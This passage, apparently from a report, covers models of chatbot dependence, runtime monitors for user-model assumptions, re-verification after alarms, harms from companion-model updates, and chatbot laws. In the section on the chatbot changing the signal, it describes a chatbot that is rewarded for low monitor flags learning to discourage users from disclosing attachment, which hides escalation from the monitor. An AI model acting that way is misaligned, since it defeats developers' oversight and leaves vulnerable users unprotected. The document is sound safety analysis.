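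A log of anonymous sessions cannot distinguish the three cases. Counting users identifies the second, but to separate the other two, a developer has to follow everyone who joined in a given week, including those who later left. In that group, 28.6% will be vulnerable if people changed, but still 2% if resilient users left. People who left no longer appear in the logs, so the developer would have to contact them another way.

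Departures can also hide harm. If people who become seriously unwell stop using the chatbot, the remaining users will look healthier than the group that signed up.

Real services probably combine all three causes. In the year-long survey described earlier, for example, emotional isolation and chatbot use each predicted a later rise in the other. The transition map describes only the distribution, so it can predict a shift without identifying its cause.

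### Tipping points

In the two-state example, a person's chance of becoming vulnerable doesn't depend on how many others are vulnerable. If the developer withdrew the chatbot at equilibrium, the vulnerable share would fall back to 2%, though it would take 63 steps to come within one percentage point of that level.

When people influence one another, a population can have two stable equilibria. A small change can then push it from one to the other, and undoing the change may not bring it back. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. An ε below 1 rules out hysteresis because it allows only one equilibrium, so the convergence results above do not apply to a population with a tipping point.

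*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) models people who work either alone or with AI. More skilled people benefit more from working alone. Skill grows with practice and fades with AI use. The benefit of working with AI shrinks as more people do it, because their work becomes more similar. People tend to copy whoever is doing better.

In a version that gives everyone the average skill, with one of the paper's settings, the advantage of using AI once skills have adjusted is

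*b* − 1 + 0.75*x*,

where *b* is the basic benefit of AI and *x* is the share of people using it. At *b* = 0.6, the advantage is −0.40 when nobody uses AI and +0.35 when everybody does. It crosses zero at 53%, so a population below that level drifts back to working alone and one above it moves towards using AI almost universally.

If the benefit rises slowly, the population jumps to high use at about 0.93 and returns to low use only when the benefit has fallen to about 0.33. The gap is much smaller when the model tracks each person's own skill. In one such setting, the jump comes at about 0.96 and the return at 0.79, because people who still work alone stay skilled, so working alone remains worthwhile for them. If skills change quickly enough compared with people's choices, the gap disappears, but the population can split into highly skilled people and people who depend on AI.

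This protection may be weaker for friendships than for skills. A person can keep a skill by practising it, but a friendship also depends on the other person. If Owen's friends also began to spend Thursdays with chatbots, he could find that none of them were available when he wanted to come back.

Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, gives a reason to doubt that real tipping points would be sharp. Simulated people solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked, or check it. Seeing others skip the check makes skipping more attractive. In a simplified version where everyone is alike, the share *u* who skip it settles where

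*u* = σ(θ(*su* − *c*)).

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function, θ measures how decisively people choose the better option, *s* is the strength of social influence, and *c* is the advantage of being careful. Two stable outcomes are possible only if θ*s* exceeds 4 and *c* lies in a certain range. With θ = 10 and *s* = 0.6, that range is only about 0.26 to 0.34.

In the full simulation, 400 people differed in ability and learned from experience. As social influence rose from 0 to 0.6, the share of choices in which people checked the AI fell from 29% to 0.2%. But the change was smooth, and whether people started with high or low trust made no difference. Such gradual change is reversible, but Biswas notes that it is harder to notice.

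The simulation also compared remedies. Making answers easier to check raised the checking rate only from 4% to 12%, while making other people's checking strongly visible raised it to 100%. Weaker settings of the second remedy produced only partial recovery.

Solé and Ruffini (2026), in *Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus*, apply the mathematics of epidemics to AI use. According to HotHardware's *Are LLMs Rotting Your Brain?*, people in their model can be uncoupled from AI, coupled to it, or dependent on it. In the model, AI use spreads from person to person, and past a critical threshold a small increase in adoption can cause widespread, lasting dependence. Solé and Ruffini propose slowing the spread and making it easier to reverse. Infobae's *Científicos alertan que la IA puede actuar como un “virus cognitivo”* (2026) notes that the paper is theoretical and has not yet been peer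 reviewed.

### How much of this rests on data

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, fit a model in which practice builds ability and handing tasks to AI erodes it. They chose forgetting rates to match declines in four fields, including a 17% drop in students' unaided exam scores after four sessions with GPT-4 and a 21% fall in doctors' detection of growths in the bowel after 12 weeks of AI assistance. Each rate comes from a single measurement, so, as they acknowledge, the fit cannot test the model.

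They also fitted the model to 102 average scores from PISA, an international school test, in 15 countries. With three parameters, it accounted for 94.6% of the variation. But they measured delegation by internet adoption rather than AI use, and many other things affect test scores over two decades.

In the simulation, ability collapses once AI reaches about 85% of human capability, under assumed values for social pressure and for how many tasks AI can do. Recovery is then very slow because the model makes learning depend on existing ability. Someone with no ability left relearns about 25 times more slowly than someone at half of full ability. That ratio follows from a constant of 0.01 that the researchers chose, and the PISA data can't test it because they include no collapse and recovery.

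False beliefs bear more directly on vulnerability than exam scores do. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models how feedback between people and language models, combined with too much trust, can entrench confident false beliefs across a population. In WildChat, a dataset of real ChatGPT conversations, the diversity of concepts fell around the release of new model versions, which the paper treats as partial support. But new versions may also have attracted different users or encouraged different tasks, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's beliefs changed.

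| Model | What changes | Tipping point | Use of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frigerio and colleagues | Unaided skill | Yes, with hysteresis in many settings | None fitted |
| Biswas | Checking of AI answers | Only in the simplified version | Reproduces known patterns, not their size |
| Solé and Ruffini | Dependence on AI | Yes | None fitted |
| Park and colleagues | Human ability | Yes, in simulation | Forgetting rates fitted, threshold simulated |
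| *The Lock-in Hypothesis* | Confident false beliefs | Feedback leads to lock-in | Partial support from real chats |

None of these models measures emotional dependence or isolation, so they cannot be used to determine whether vulnerability has a tipping point or where it would lie. A developer who takes the possibility seriously has to check every equilibrium the population could reach. A small pilot would not reveal a threshold that appears only when half of a person's friends use the system. Withdrawing the new version also might not return the population to its earlier state.

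## Monitoring whether the user model still holds

People can change long after a chatbot's release in ways that pilots did not reveal. Developers therefore need an assumption monitor, a program that checks during use whether the user model behind a guarantee still fits how users behave. The monitor can detect that the guarantee no longer applies, but it cannot correct the model.

### Proving a property and then watching its assumptions

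In *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016) use a model checker to prove, before a delivery robot runs, that it always stops before hitting a moving obstacle, provided that no obstacle exceeds an assumed limit. In their illustration the limit is 0.2 and the environment stays below 0.15, so the proof applies. If the environment later reaches 0.25, a monitor detects the violation and the robot enters a state from which it can brake without a collision.

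The proof covers every course of events the model allows, far more than anyone could observe, while the monitor follows only what actually happens but doesn't depend on the model being right.

One obstacle moving faster than an assumed speed limit is enough to refute that limit. But one user becoming more attached to a chatbot doesn't refute an assumed escalation rate of 6% per turn, because the model predicts that some users will escalate, so a chatbot's monitor has to accumulate evidence over many turns. Chatbots also have no obvious equivalent of braking, so choosing how to respond to an alarm is a separate problem.

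### A user's state and the model of that user

An assumption monitor checks the user model by testing whether people like Owen become attached to the chatbot as often as the model predicts. A state monitor, such as a distress classifier, instead estimates whether Owen is attached now.

A check on individual users can raise an alarm when a check on the user model does not, and vice versa. If the model predicts that one user in twenty will become attached, finding that Owen is attached is not evidence against it. A thousand users may also all seem fine this week while moving towards attachment twice as fast as the model predicts.

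A state monitor also depends on the user model, because it uses the model's transition probabilities to compute each new state estimate. If users escalate faster than any of Picano and Niyato's candidate models allow, for example, the planner's estimates will tend to lag behind the users' actual states.

### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

Suppose a developer runs a conventional statistical test, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, after each new batch of data. Even if the user model is correct, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five tests, 19% after ten and 37% after 100. With enough tests, a false alarm becomes almost certain. Testing only once, after six months, would keep the chance at 5%, but the developer would learn of any problem up to six months late.

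An anytime-valid test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the developer checks and however long the monitoring lasts. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who bets against the user model. The gambler starts with a capital of 1, and each turn multiplies it by a payoff that depends on what the user does. The payoffs must be fair, meaning that the capital does not grow on average if the model is right.

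The monitor raises an alarm when the capital reaches 20, which limits false alarms to 5%. If the model is right, a gambler who stops on reaching 20 still has an average capital of at most 1. But if more than one run in twenty reached 20, those runs alone would bring the average above 1. This result is called Ville's inequality, and it gives a threshold of 1/α for a false-alarm limit α.

### An escalation rate twice as high as assumed

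Suppose that a guarantee assumes users escalate in at most 6% of turns, while the true rate is 12%. Suppose also, for now, that the monitor can see every escalation. A likelihood-ratio monitor divides the probability of each outcome at the suspected rate by its probability at the assumed rate:

escalation: 0.12 / 0.06 = 2

no escalation: 0.88 / 0.94 ≈ 0.936.

At the assumed rate, the average payoff is 0.06 × 2 + 0.94 × 0.936 ≈ 1, so the bet is fair. At any lower rate, the average is below 1, so the false-alarm limit holds for every user who satisfies the assumption.

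At the true rate, the logarithm of the capital grows each turn by an average of

0.12 × ln 2 + 0.88 × ln 0.936 ≈ 0.0832 − 0.0580 ≈ 0.0251.

Reaching 20 therefore takes about ln 20 / 0.0251 ≈ 120 turns. In that time the user escalates about 14 times, compared with 7 at the assumed rate. These are averages, so a particular run may take many more or fewer turns.

Smaller errors take far longer to detect, even with the best payoffs for each rate:

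| True escalation rate | Turns to an alarm |
|---|---|
| 24% | 18 |
| 12% | 120 |
| 9% | 430 |
| 8% | 930 |
| 6.17% | nearly 120,000 |

The error in the last row, 0.17 percentage points, is enough to use up the 5% tolerance of a 30-turn guarantee. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that a guarantee holds, unless the monitor has data from very many turns.

The monitor's payoffs also have to be designed for roughly the right rate. Payoffs designed for 12% lose capital on average if the true rate is below about 8.7%, so this monitor would probably never detect a rise to 8%. One remedy is to split the starting capital equally among three bets, on 8%, 12% and 24%. If the true rate is 12%, the matching bet then has to grow 60-fold instead of 20-fold, which takes about 163 turns instead of 120.

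### Changes that begin late

The simple monitor is slow to detect a change in a user who has fit the model for weeks, because its capital shrinks while the model holds. After 300 turns at the assumed rate of 6%, or about five weeks at eight turns a day, the capital would typically be down to 0.2% of its starting value. If the rate then doubled, the monitor would take about 363 turns to raise an alarm.

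*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps part of the capital in reserve and releases it at intervals, so that new bets start without the old losses. With one of its schedules and a new bet every 100 turns, the bet that starts at turn 300 receives 3.8% of the original capital and would raise the alarm after about 250 turns. The total false-alarm limit stays at 5% because the new bets use existing capital.

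This method checks a proof's certificate, a number calculated from the system's state that should fall, or at least not rise, on average. For a chatbot, the certificate could be the risk of harm calculated for the remaining turns. If that risk keeps rising on average, the guarantee may no longer hold, whichever probability in the user model is wrong.

### Scoring the model's predictions

A developer may also want to know how well the model predicts, without first choosing a specific error to look for. Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Monitoring*, compare each prediction with the next observed state and score the difference. "Alignment" here means agreement between a model and the system it describes. One of their scores, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors over all possible outcomes. If the model gives escalation a 6% chance, the score is

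after an escalation: (0.06 − 1)² + (0.94 − 0)² ≈ 1.767

after no escalation: (0.06 − 0)² + (0.94 − 1)² ≈ 0.007.

Lower scores are better. The average would be 0.113 if users escalated at 6% and 0.218 if they escalated at 12%. The monitor puts an interval around the average score so far. These intervals form a confidence sequence, which means there is a set probability, such as at least 95%, that every one of them contains the true expected average up to that point. The developer can therefore check the interval after every turn without raising the false-alarm rate.

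This generality makes the interval slower. With the published formula, it would take roughly 870 turns to exclude 0.113 in the escalation example, compared with 120 for the likelihood-ratio monitor. The interval could also exclude 0.113 because users escalated less often than predicted, which would not threaten the guarantee.

Henzinger and colleagues tested their monitors on eight standard simulated systems. One version compares two models to determine which predicts better. When they corrupted a model by inverting its probabilities, the monitor needed about 29 to 52 observations on average to identify it as worse than the true model. When they added moderate noise instead, the monitor needed about 71 to 105 observations on five systems and reached no decision within 1,000 on the other three. A developer could use this version to compare the current user model with a more cautious one.

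Another version gives some states and transitions more weight than others. In one example, a system is safe as long as it stays within a certain set of states, and the weighted monitor detected departures from that set sooner than the ordinary one. A chatbot developer could give more weight to users one stage away from harm, for whom a wrong transition probability matters most.

### Testing a whole set of models

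A cautious guarantee covers a range of user models, so its monitor should raise an alarm only when none of them fits. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, use bets that are fair under every model in the set. The probabilities may change from turn to turn within the set, so an ordinary bad week does not count as evidence against the set. They prove that, for a broad class of such sets, every valid monitor has a betting counterpart that raises the alarm at least as early in every run.

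Since the true probabilities are unknown, their monitor runs 300 different bets at once and averages their capital. They tested it on 925 combinations of simulated system, error and model. When the set of models included the true one, false alarms stayed below 5% in every case. When it did not, their monitor missed 5.0% of the runs in which an ideal monitor, given the true probabilities, raised an alarm, compared with 15.8% and 21.5% for two older designs.

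A wider set makes the guarantee more robust but slows the monitor down. If the guarantee allows escalation rates of up to 7.5% instead of 6%, detecting a true rate of 12% takes about 240 turns instead of 120.

### Monitoring cues when the stage is hidden

So far we have assumed that each escalation is directly observable. In practice, the only evidence available to the monitor is cues in what people write. Henzinger and colleagues leave such partly hidden systems to future work. The method of Kurečka and colleagues can in principle handle them by testing predictions of the next cue instead of the next stage.

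Cues carry much less information. Suppose that a detector flags 70% of turns with an escalation and 10% of turns without one. The share of flagged turns is then

at the assumed rate: 0.06 × 70% + 0.94 × 10% = 13.6%

at the true rate: 0.12 × 70% + 0.88 × 10% = 17.2%.

Even with the best payoffs, telling these two rates apart takes about 580 turns, almost five times as long as before.

The cause of an alarm is also uncertain. If users escalate on the assumed 6% of turns but the detector wrongly flags 14% of the others, it flags 17.4% of all turns, which looks much like a doubled escalation rate. After an alarm, the developer still has to find out which part of the model is wrong.

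Using the whole conversation reduces errors in the user model but still leaves many. Picano and Niyato's planner misjudged the stage of its simulated users in 44% of turns when it used the whole conversation, and would have misjudged it in 65.5% using only the latest message.

Some records will also have gaps, for instance when a user deletes a conversation. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) describes a method that keeps a missing value as an unknown in the equations instead of guessing it. In the paper's example, a monitor checks whether a computer's load, added up over a few readings, exceeds 15. With one reading missing, a method based on ranges can only narrow the total to between 12 and 20. The symbolic method gives a total of exactly 16, because the missing reading has dropped out of the sum. This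 method works for fixed rules, such as a limit on hours of use over three days, but it does not test probabilities.

### Pooled and individual monitoring

At eight turns a day, one user takes about 15 days to produce 120 turns. A service with many users could collect that many within seconds, so pooling their data makes the monitor much faster. But a pooled monitor tests the average, which can hide harm to a small group. Suppose 95% of users escalate in 5% of turns and the other 5% escalate in 24%:

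0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 24% = 5.95%.

The average is below the assumed 6%, so a pooled monitor will probably never raise an alarm.

Giacobbe and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated building with an 8% heating loss. The certificate's condition failed in some states but held on average. A monitor that weighted all past observations equally detected this failure in none of 50 runs. One that gave more weight to observations from similar states detected it in all 50, though typically with a delay of about 3,000 observations.

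Monitoring each user separately avoids the averaging but multiplies the false alarms. With a million users and a 5% limit on each user's chance of a false alarm, up to 50,000 users could trigger one. To keep the chance of even one false alarm across all users below 5%, each monitor would need a threshold of 20 million, and detecting a 12% rate would take about 670 turns per user.

A compromise is to pool data from similar people. With 20 groups and a threshold of 400 for each, the total false-alarm limit is still 5%, and detecting a 12% rate takes about 240 turns from the group combined. But the groups must separate the people at risk from the rest. If the 5% who escalate quickly are spread evenly across the 20 groups, every group averages 5.95%.

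Kurečka and colleagues use a walker on a row of 13 cells to show how much the grouping matters. In the model, each step goes in the intended direction 65% to 85% of the time, but the model omits a wind that pushes the walker to the right. When the walker mostly tried to go left, a monitor that learned about each cell separately took about 2,100 steps to raise an alarm. One that used only the predicted probabilities took about 1,200, and one that also used the walker's position took about 350. When the walker tried both directions equally often, the errors cancelled out and the monitor that used only the predicted probabilities could not detect them. In a chat service, the useful additional information might be the time of day or how much someone uses the chatbot.

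A developer who does not know which groups to form can run a separate bet for each user and raise an alarm when the average capital across all users reaches 20. Averaging keeps the false-alarm limit, and Giacobbe and colleagues use it in a similar way to combine different betting strategies. In the example where 5% of users escalate fast, bets designed for a 24% rate would multiply those users' average capital by about 1.57 per turn. With a million users, the overall average would pass 20 after about 14 turns per user, even though the pooled escalation rate looks normal. The alarm would show that the model fails for some users, but it would not reliably identify them.

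### When the chatbot changes the signal

All these calculations assume that the link between a user's stage and the cues stays the same. The chatbot can change that link. For instance, if it asks Owen whom he talks to, a monitor that ignores the question may raise an alarm even though his attachment has not changed.

A missed alarm is more dangerous. Suppose the escalation rate has doubled to 12%, but users have begun to write less openly. If the detector now flags only 35% of escalations, it flags

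0.12 × 35% + 0.88 × 10% = 13.0%

of all turns. This is below the 13.6% that the model predicts, so the monitor will probably stay silent while people are escalating twice as fast as assumed.

Training can produce the same result without anyone intending it. If a developer rewards the chatbot for keeping flags low, the chatbot may learn to discourage people from writing about their attachment, even if this doesn't make them less attached. Keeping the monitor's output out of the training data would reduce this risk.

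The developer cannot detect concealment from chat logs alone, but it could regularly survey a random sample of users and compare their answers with the stages inferred from their messages. If the two increasingly disagree, the cue probabilities need correcting. Users may conceal things in a survey too, but a chatbot's replies probably affect survey answers less than they affect the user's next message.

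### Alarms that come after the harm

The monitor may be too slow for an individual user. Suppose a user moves through Picano and Niyato's five stages with neutral replies throughout, a 12% chance per turn of moving up a stage and their 1/8 chance of moving back down. A user who starts by treating the chatbot as a tool would reach the harmful stage after 87 turns on average, while the alarm typically comes at turn 120. By then, about three quarters of such users would have reached the harmful stage, compared with a fifth if the chance of moving up were the assumed 6%.

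Raising the alarm at a capital of 5 instead of 20 would cut the delay to about 64 turns, but the false-alarm limit would rise to 20%. Protecting Owen himself therefore still requires state monitoring. The assumption monitor mainly protects people who start using the chatbot later, or are still in an early stage when there is enough evidence from everyone else.

Pooling also makes slower, more reliable measurements practical. Suppose a model assumes that 6% of resilient users become vulnerable each week, the true figure is 12%, and a weekly questionnaire measures this accurately. One person would need more than two years to provide 120 weekly answers, but 120 people could provide them in a week. Those 120 person-weeks are far fewer than the 217,000 needed for a precise estimate, so a developer who cannot measure the user model precisely can still find out whether it is badly wrong.

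## Re-checking after an alarm, and the side effects of changing the system

When the assumption monitor raises an alarm, the developer has to restore the guarantee. Stopping the chatbot without warning would deprive some users of their main source of comfort, so the developer has to plan the response in advance.

### From an alarm to a restored guarantee

The response has four steps:

1. Restrict the chatbot to a fallback, a limited mode that the developer has already checked.
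2. Re-estimate the user model from recent data.
3. Repeat the formal check with the new numbers (re-verification).
4. Restore the chatbot if it passes. If it fails, redesign it and check the new version.

A fallback might drop the companion persona and give only protective replies, while still helping with letters and recipes. The developer should check the fallback against a wider range of user models than was used for the original chatbot, because an alarm means people are not behaving as expected.

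Suppose that an alarm comes when 28.6% of users are vulnerable, the long-run share in the two-state example. With the same illustrative rates as before, the developer's options compare as follows:

| Response | Vulnerable after 10 sessions | Vulnerable in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| Protective replies only | 15.2% | 9.1% |
| Switch the chatbot off | 17.7% | 2.0% |

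Protective replies do better than switching the chatbot off until about the 22nd session, when switching it off starts to do better. The table leaves out any distress that switching it off causes.

The developer also has to find out what went wrong. *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime* (Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2012) usefully distinguishes three sources a failure can have. The chatbot may not follow its specification, for instance if it sympathises when the planner has chosen to redirect. Users may differ from the user model. Or the requirement may be wrong, perhaps because it counts affection for an AI companion as harm. New estimates of users' behaviour help only with the second problem.

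### A formula derived once

Runtime quantitative verification repeats a probabilistic check while the software is in use. Calinescu and colleagues illustrate it with a medical system that sends patients' data to an analysis service and raises an alarm after 12% of successful analyses. At most 0.5% of analyses may lead to a failed alarm. If the alarm service fails with probability *x* and the analysis service with probability *y*, the probability to check is

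(1 − *y*) × 0.12 × *x*.

At *x* = 4% and *y* = 0.15%, this is 0.479%, just within the limit. If monitoring raises the estimate of *x* to 4.2%, the result is 0.503%, and the software looks for a more reliable alarm service. Deriving the formula is the hard part, but a model checker does it only once, before release. Putting in new numbers afterwards takes almost no time, however large the system is.

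The two-state example has a formula too. If *a* is the chance per session that a resilient user becomes vulnerable, and *r* is the chance that a vulnerable user recovers, then in the long run

harm per session = 0.1% + 4.9% × *a* / (*a* + *r*).

With a limit of 1%, the results are:

| *a* | *r* | Harm per session | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 1.50% | Fails |
| 2% | 10% | 0.92% | Passes |
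| 2.5% | 10% | 1.08% | Fails |

The chatbot passes whenever *r* is at least about 4.4 times *a*, so at *a* = 2% recovery has to reach 8.9%. The last row shows that the chatbot is still over the limit if the change that doubles recovery also makes slightly more people vulnerable, for instance because some find the new replies cold.

The formula also shows which number needs the most careful measurement. *Supporting self-adaptation via quantitative verification and sensitivity analysis at run time* (Filieri, Tamburrelli and Ghezzi) combines this kind of check with sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a result changes when an input changes. Near the values in the first row, raising recovery by one percentage point reduces harm by about 0.2 points, while lowering *a* by one point reduces it by about 0.5.

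### Estimating the new rates

A wrong or outdated rate makes the repeated check as misleading as the first. Gerasimou and Zhao (2026), in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, describe the standard way to update one:

new estimate = (*n*₀ × old estimate + *n* × observed rate) / (*n*₀ + *n*).

Here *n* is the number of new observations, and *n*₀ is the number of observations the old estimate counts as. Suppose the old estimate of recovery, 5%, counts as 200 observations. After a redesign, vulnerable users recover in 40 of 400 sessions. The new estimate is 8.3%, which gives a harm of 1.05%, so the redesigned chatbot fails, even though it would pass on the observed rate of 10% alone.

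The old data describe a chatbot no longer in use, so the developer has good reason to give them little weight. But without them, 400 sessions are consistent with a recovery rate of about 7% to 13%, and therefore with harm of 0.76% to 1.18%. If the true recovery rate is 10%, the low end of the recovery range rises above 8.9% only after about 2,800 sessions with users known to be vulnerable. The fallback may have to stay in place for most of that time, while the developer tries the redesigned version on a smaller group.

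Gerasimou and Zhao's method can help estimate the rates from facts about the whole system when nobody can observe them directly. For example, people who run a fruit-picking robot may not know how often its arm misses, but they know how long a mission takes and that 80% of missions succeed. A chatbot's developer could use surveys in the same way, but one survey result is not enough, because a vulnerable share of 28.6% fits *a* = 2% with *r* = 5% and *a* = 4% with *r* = 10% equally well. Asking people how long their vulnerable periods last would distinguish the two, since the average is 20 sessions in the first case and 10 in the second.

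The long-run check also leaves out the first sessions after the redesign. With 28.6% of users vulnerable at the start, harm stays above 1% for 16 sessions even if recovery is 10%.

### When the update itself does harm

Patients in the medical example do not care which company sends the alarm, but users of a companion chatbot may be attached to the part that the developer replaces.

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by De Freitas and his colleagues of 54,861 Reddit posts about two such replacements. In February 2023 the company behind Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. Adults outside Italy lost the feature too, and some took this as a romantic rejection. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which users reportedly found colder and less sycophantic than its predecessor. The researchers compared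 posts from the 30 days before each update with posts from the 30 days after. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Many users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else.

Among posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "suicide". These figures do not measure the share of users whom the updates harmed, because Reddit attracts heavy users, upset people probably post more, and words in a post are not a diagnosis. But given the timing, the updates probably caused at least part of the increase. De Freitas worries that attachment to an AI exposes people to emotional harm from what the company does next, though he does not consider the attachment itself a problem. This induced vulnerability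 may go unnoticed until the product changes.

OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users because the reaction to its replacement was so strong, as Keeman and Keeman recount. It later announced that it would end access through its programming interface in February 2026. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protest, one user explains that a companion could not survive the change: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Yet in the scripted tests described earlier, GPT-5-mini detected crises better than GPT-4o. An update can therefore improve a chatbot's safety scores and still hurt people who relied on the old version.

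Giving people a choice about switching models might reduce their anger more than their grief. According to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*, posts that described the switch as forced contained more demands for rights and fair treatment. Grief and attachment language appeared at similar rates regardless of how forced the switch seemed (13.6%, 17.1% and 12.9%). The study describes this finding as suggestive because the sample was small.

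Reactions also differ between populations. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) examined posts from the first days after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and found that 78.4% of Japanese posts and 38.2% of English posts framed the change in terms of attachment. People who post in the two languages may differ in other ways, but a developer who tests an update only on English speakers could underestimate the distress it causes among other users.

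An update can be worth making even if it causes a single shock of this kind. Suppose the redesign that raises recovery to 10% also makes a tenth of resilient users vulnerable on the day of the switch. The vulnerable share jumps from 28.6% to 35.7%, and harm rises from 1.5% to 1.85%. Harm then stays above 1% for 19 sessions instead of 16. Even so, after ten sessions users have suffered less harm in total than if the developer had changed nothing. But the people harmed by the switch may not be the ones who benefit, and for someone in acute distress the first few sessions matter most.

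### Gentler ways to change or end a companion

Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, report that no platform has deliberately designed how such relationships end. They expect more endings as laws to protect vulnerable users spread. *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, a summary of research posted on OpenAI's community forum, lists these proposals: advance notice, a gradual "sunset mode", chat records that users can keep, and a review of the psychological impact before each major update. Nobody has yet tested the proposed designs with users. *The GPT-4o Shock* similarly recommends gradual rollouts and a short period when both versions are available.

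These measures conflict with the reason for the update. If the old version failed its check, every extra week it stays available exposes people to it, and the most attached users will probably be the last to leave. A developer could keep the familiar name, tone and memories but remove the behaviour that caused the harm, such as pleading with users to stay. Some attached users would still notice the change.

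A gradual rollout does let the developer measure how much distress the change causes, by choosing at random who switches first and comparing them with users who haven't switched yet. The developer can then stop the change before it reaches everyone.

*Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes users who try to preserve a companion by moving it to another platform or writing instructions to restore its old behaviour. Either can make the developer's figures look better than they should.

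### Replies that close the conversation

A chatbot can also withdraw from a person while still replying. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), Judd, Vaz and colleagues had 43 therapists and trainees play fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model. In each of seven turns, the client disclosed one new risk factor, such as hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt. Participants put each disclosure into their own words, then marked which of five recommended features the reply contained.

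Nearly every reply expressed empathy and urged the client to seek help, but only 41% named a specific resource such as a crisis line, and 14% invited the client to keep talking about the problem. These invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. When the latest disclosure was past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8% on the seventh turn, about a sixth of its level on the first. Over the same turns, the model became more likely to acknowledge the risk.

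This runs against clinical practice. Judd and colleagues cite evidence that asking about suicide does not cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. A person who has told a chatbot something they could not tell anyone else may take a polite referral as rejection and disclose less to both the chatbot and the monitor next time.

The experiment does not show why the invitations declined. Each turn added exactly one risk factor, so risk factors increased with conversation length, and a model might invite less discussion late in any conversation. The study also tested only one model and used fictional clients, so it did not measure how real people react. A developer could find out whether length explains the decline by running conversations of the same length with neutral remarks in place of the disclosures. Any fallback should pass that test too, because a mode that answers distress only with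 a phone number could look safe in the logs while driving people away.

### Measures that companies and laws already impose

*AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), found that 16 US states passed chatbot laws in the first seven months of 2026. New York passed the first such law in 2025, requiring operators of AI companions to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm. California's SB 243 followed the same year and became a model for several other states. It requires a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and it bans sexually explicit material for users known to be minors. Operators must also tell minors that the chatbot is not human and remind them every three hours to take a break.

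China's rules on humanlike AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 went further than the American laws. Under the draft, providers were to assess users' emotions and dependence and to intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction. The draft also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

These measures differ in what sets them off:

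| Measure | Where | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | SB 243 for minors; most state proposals | The clock |
| Break reminder | SB 243 for minors; China's draft | The clock |
| Limits on sexual content | SB 243 | Age |
| Crisis response | New York; most state proposals | Signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Response to growing dependence | China's draft; Virginia's SB 796, not passed | A change in the user over time |

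Only the last two respond to the user's condition, and a crisis response usually comes after the slower changes have happened. Ruth could talk to her companion for an hour every evening for a year, lose touch with everyone else, and never receive a break reminder. These reminders may help someone who has lost track of time, although a short break does little for fatigue.

Crisis referral is the easiest measure for researchers to test. JCOTS describes a 2025 study that tested 25 chatbots with simulated adolescent health emergencies. General-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and named specific resources in 73.3% of cases. For companion chatbots, which are sold for emotional closeness, the figures were 22.2% and 11.1%. A good referral in a test does not show that a real teenager would call the number.

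Contacting someone else on the user's behalf is a stronger step. Virginia's SB 796 would have required operators to try to notify emergency services within 24 hours if a user showed signs of a mental-health crisis. If most alarms are false, as in the earlier example where 12% were correct, most of these notifications would be mistakes. Alerting a trusted contact whom the user named in advance is less drastic because the user has agreed to it. But some users have nobody to name, and a contact can become unsuitable. If Owen had named his brother in the first week, an alert in the fourth week would have gone to the person he suspected of plotting against him.

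Companies have added their own limits for minors. OpenAI predicts users' ages from their behaviour, gives a restricted version to those it believes are under 18, and lets parents link their accounts to their children's. Google's chatbot does not act as a companion to minors. Character.AI stopped offering minors open-ended chat in 2025. Common Sense Media, a group that rates products for children, still considers these companies' chatbots high risk or worse. JCOTS found little public information on how well voluntary safeguards work and noted that minors can get around many age checks. Age limits also don't protect adults, who suffer similar harms according to the report.

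A ban can hurt the teenagers it is meant to protect. JCOTS cites a study of 318 Reddit posts by self-described teenagers who used Character.AI, some of whom reported obsessive use, lost sleep and withdrawal symptoms. For them, the end of open-ended chat removed a source of both harm and comfort. None of the provisions that JCOTS lists as common to most state proposals covers how a company should change or withdraw a chatbot. Lawmakers could require companies to give advance notice and check how a change affects existing users, including those whom the old version had made dependent.
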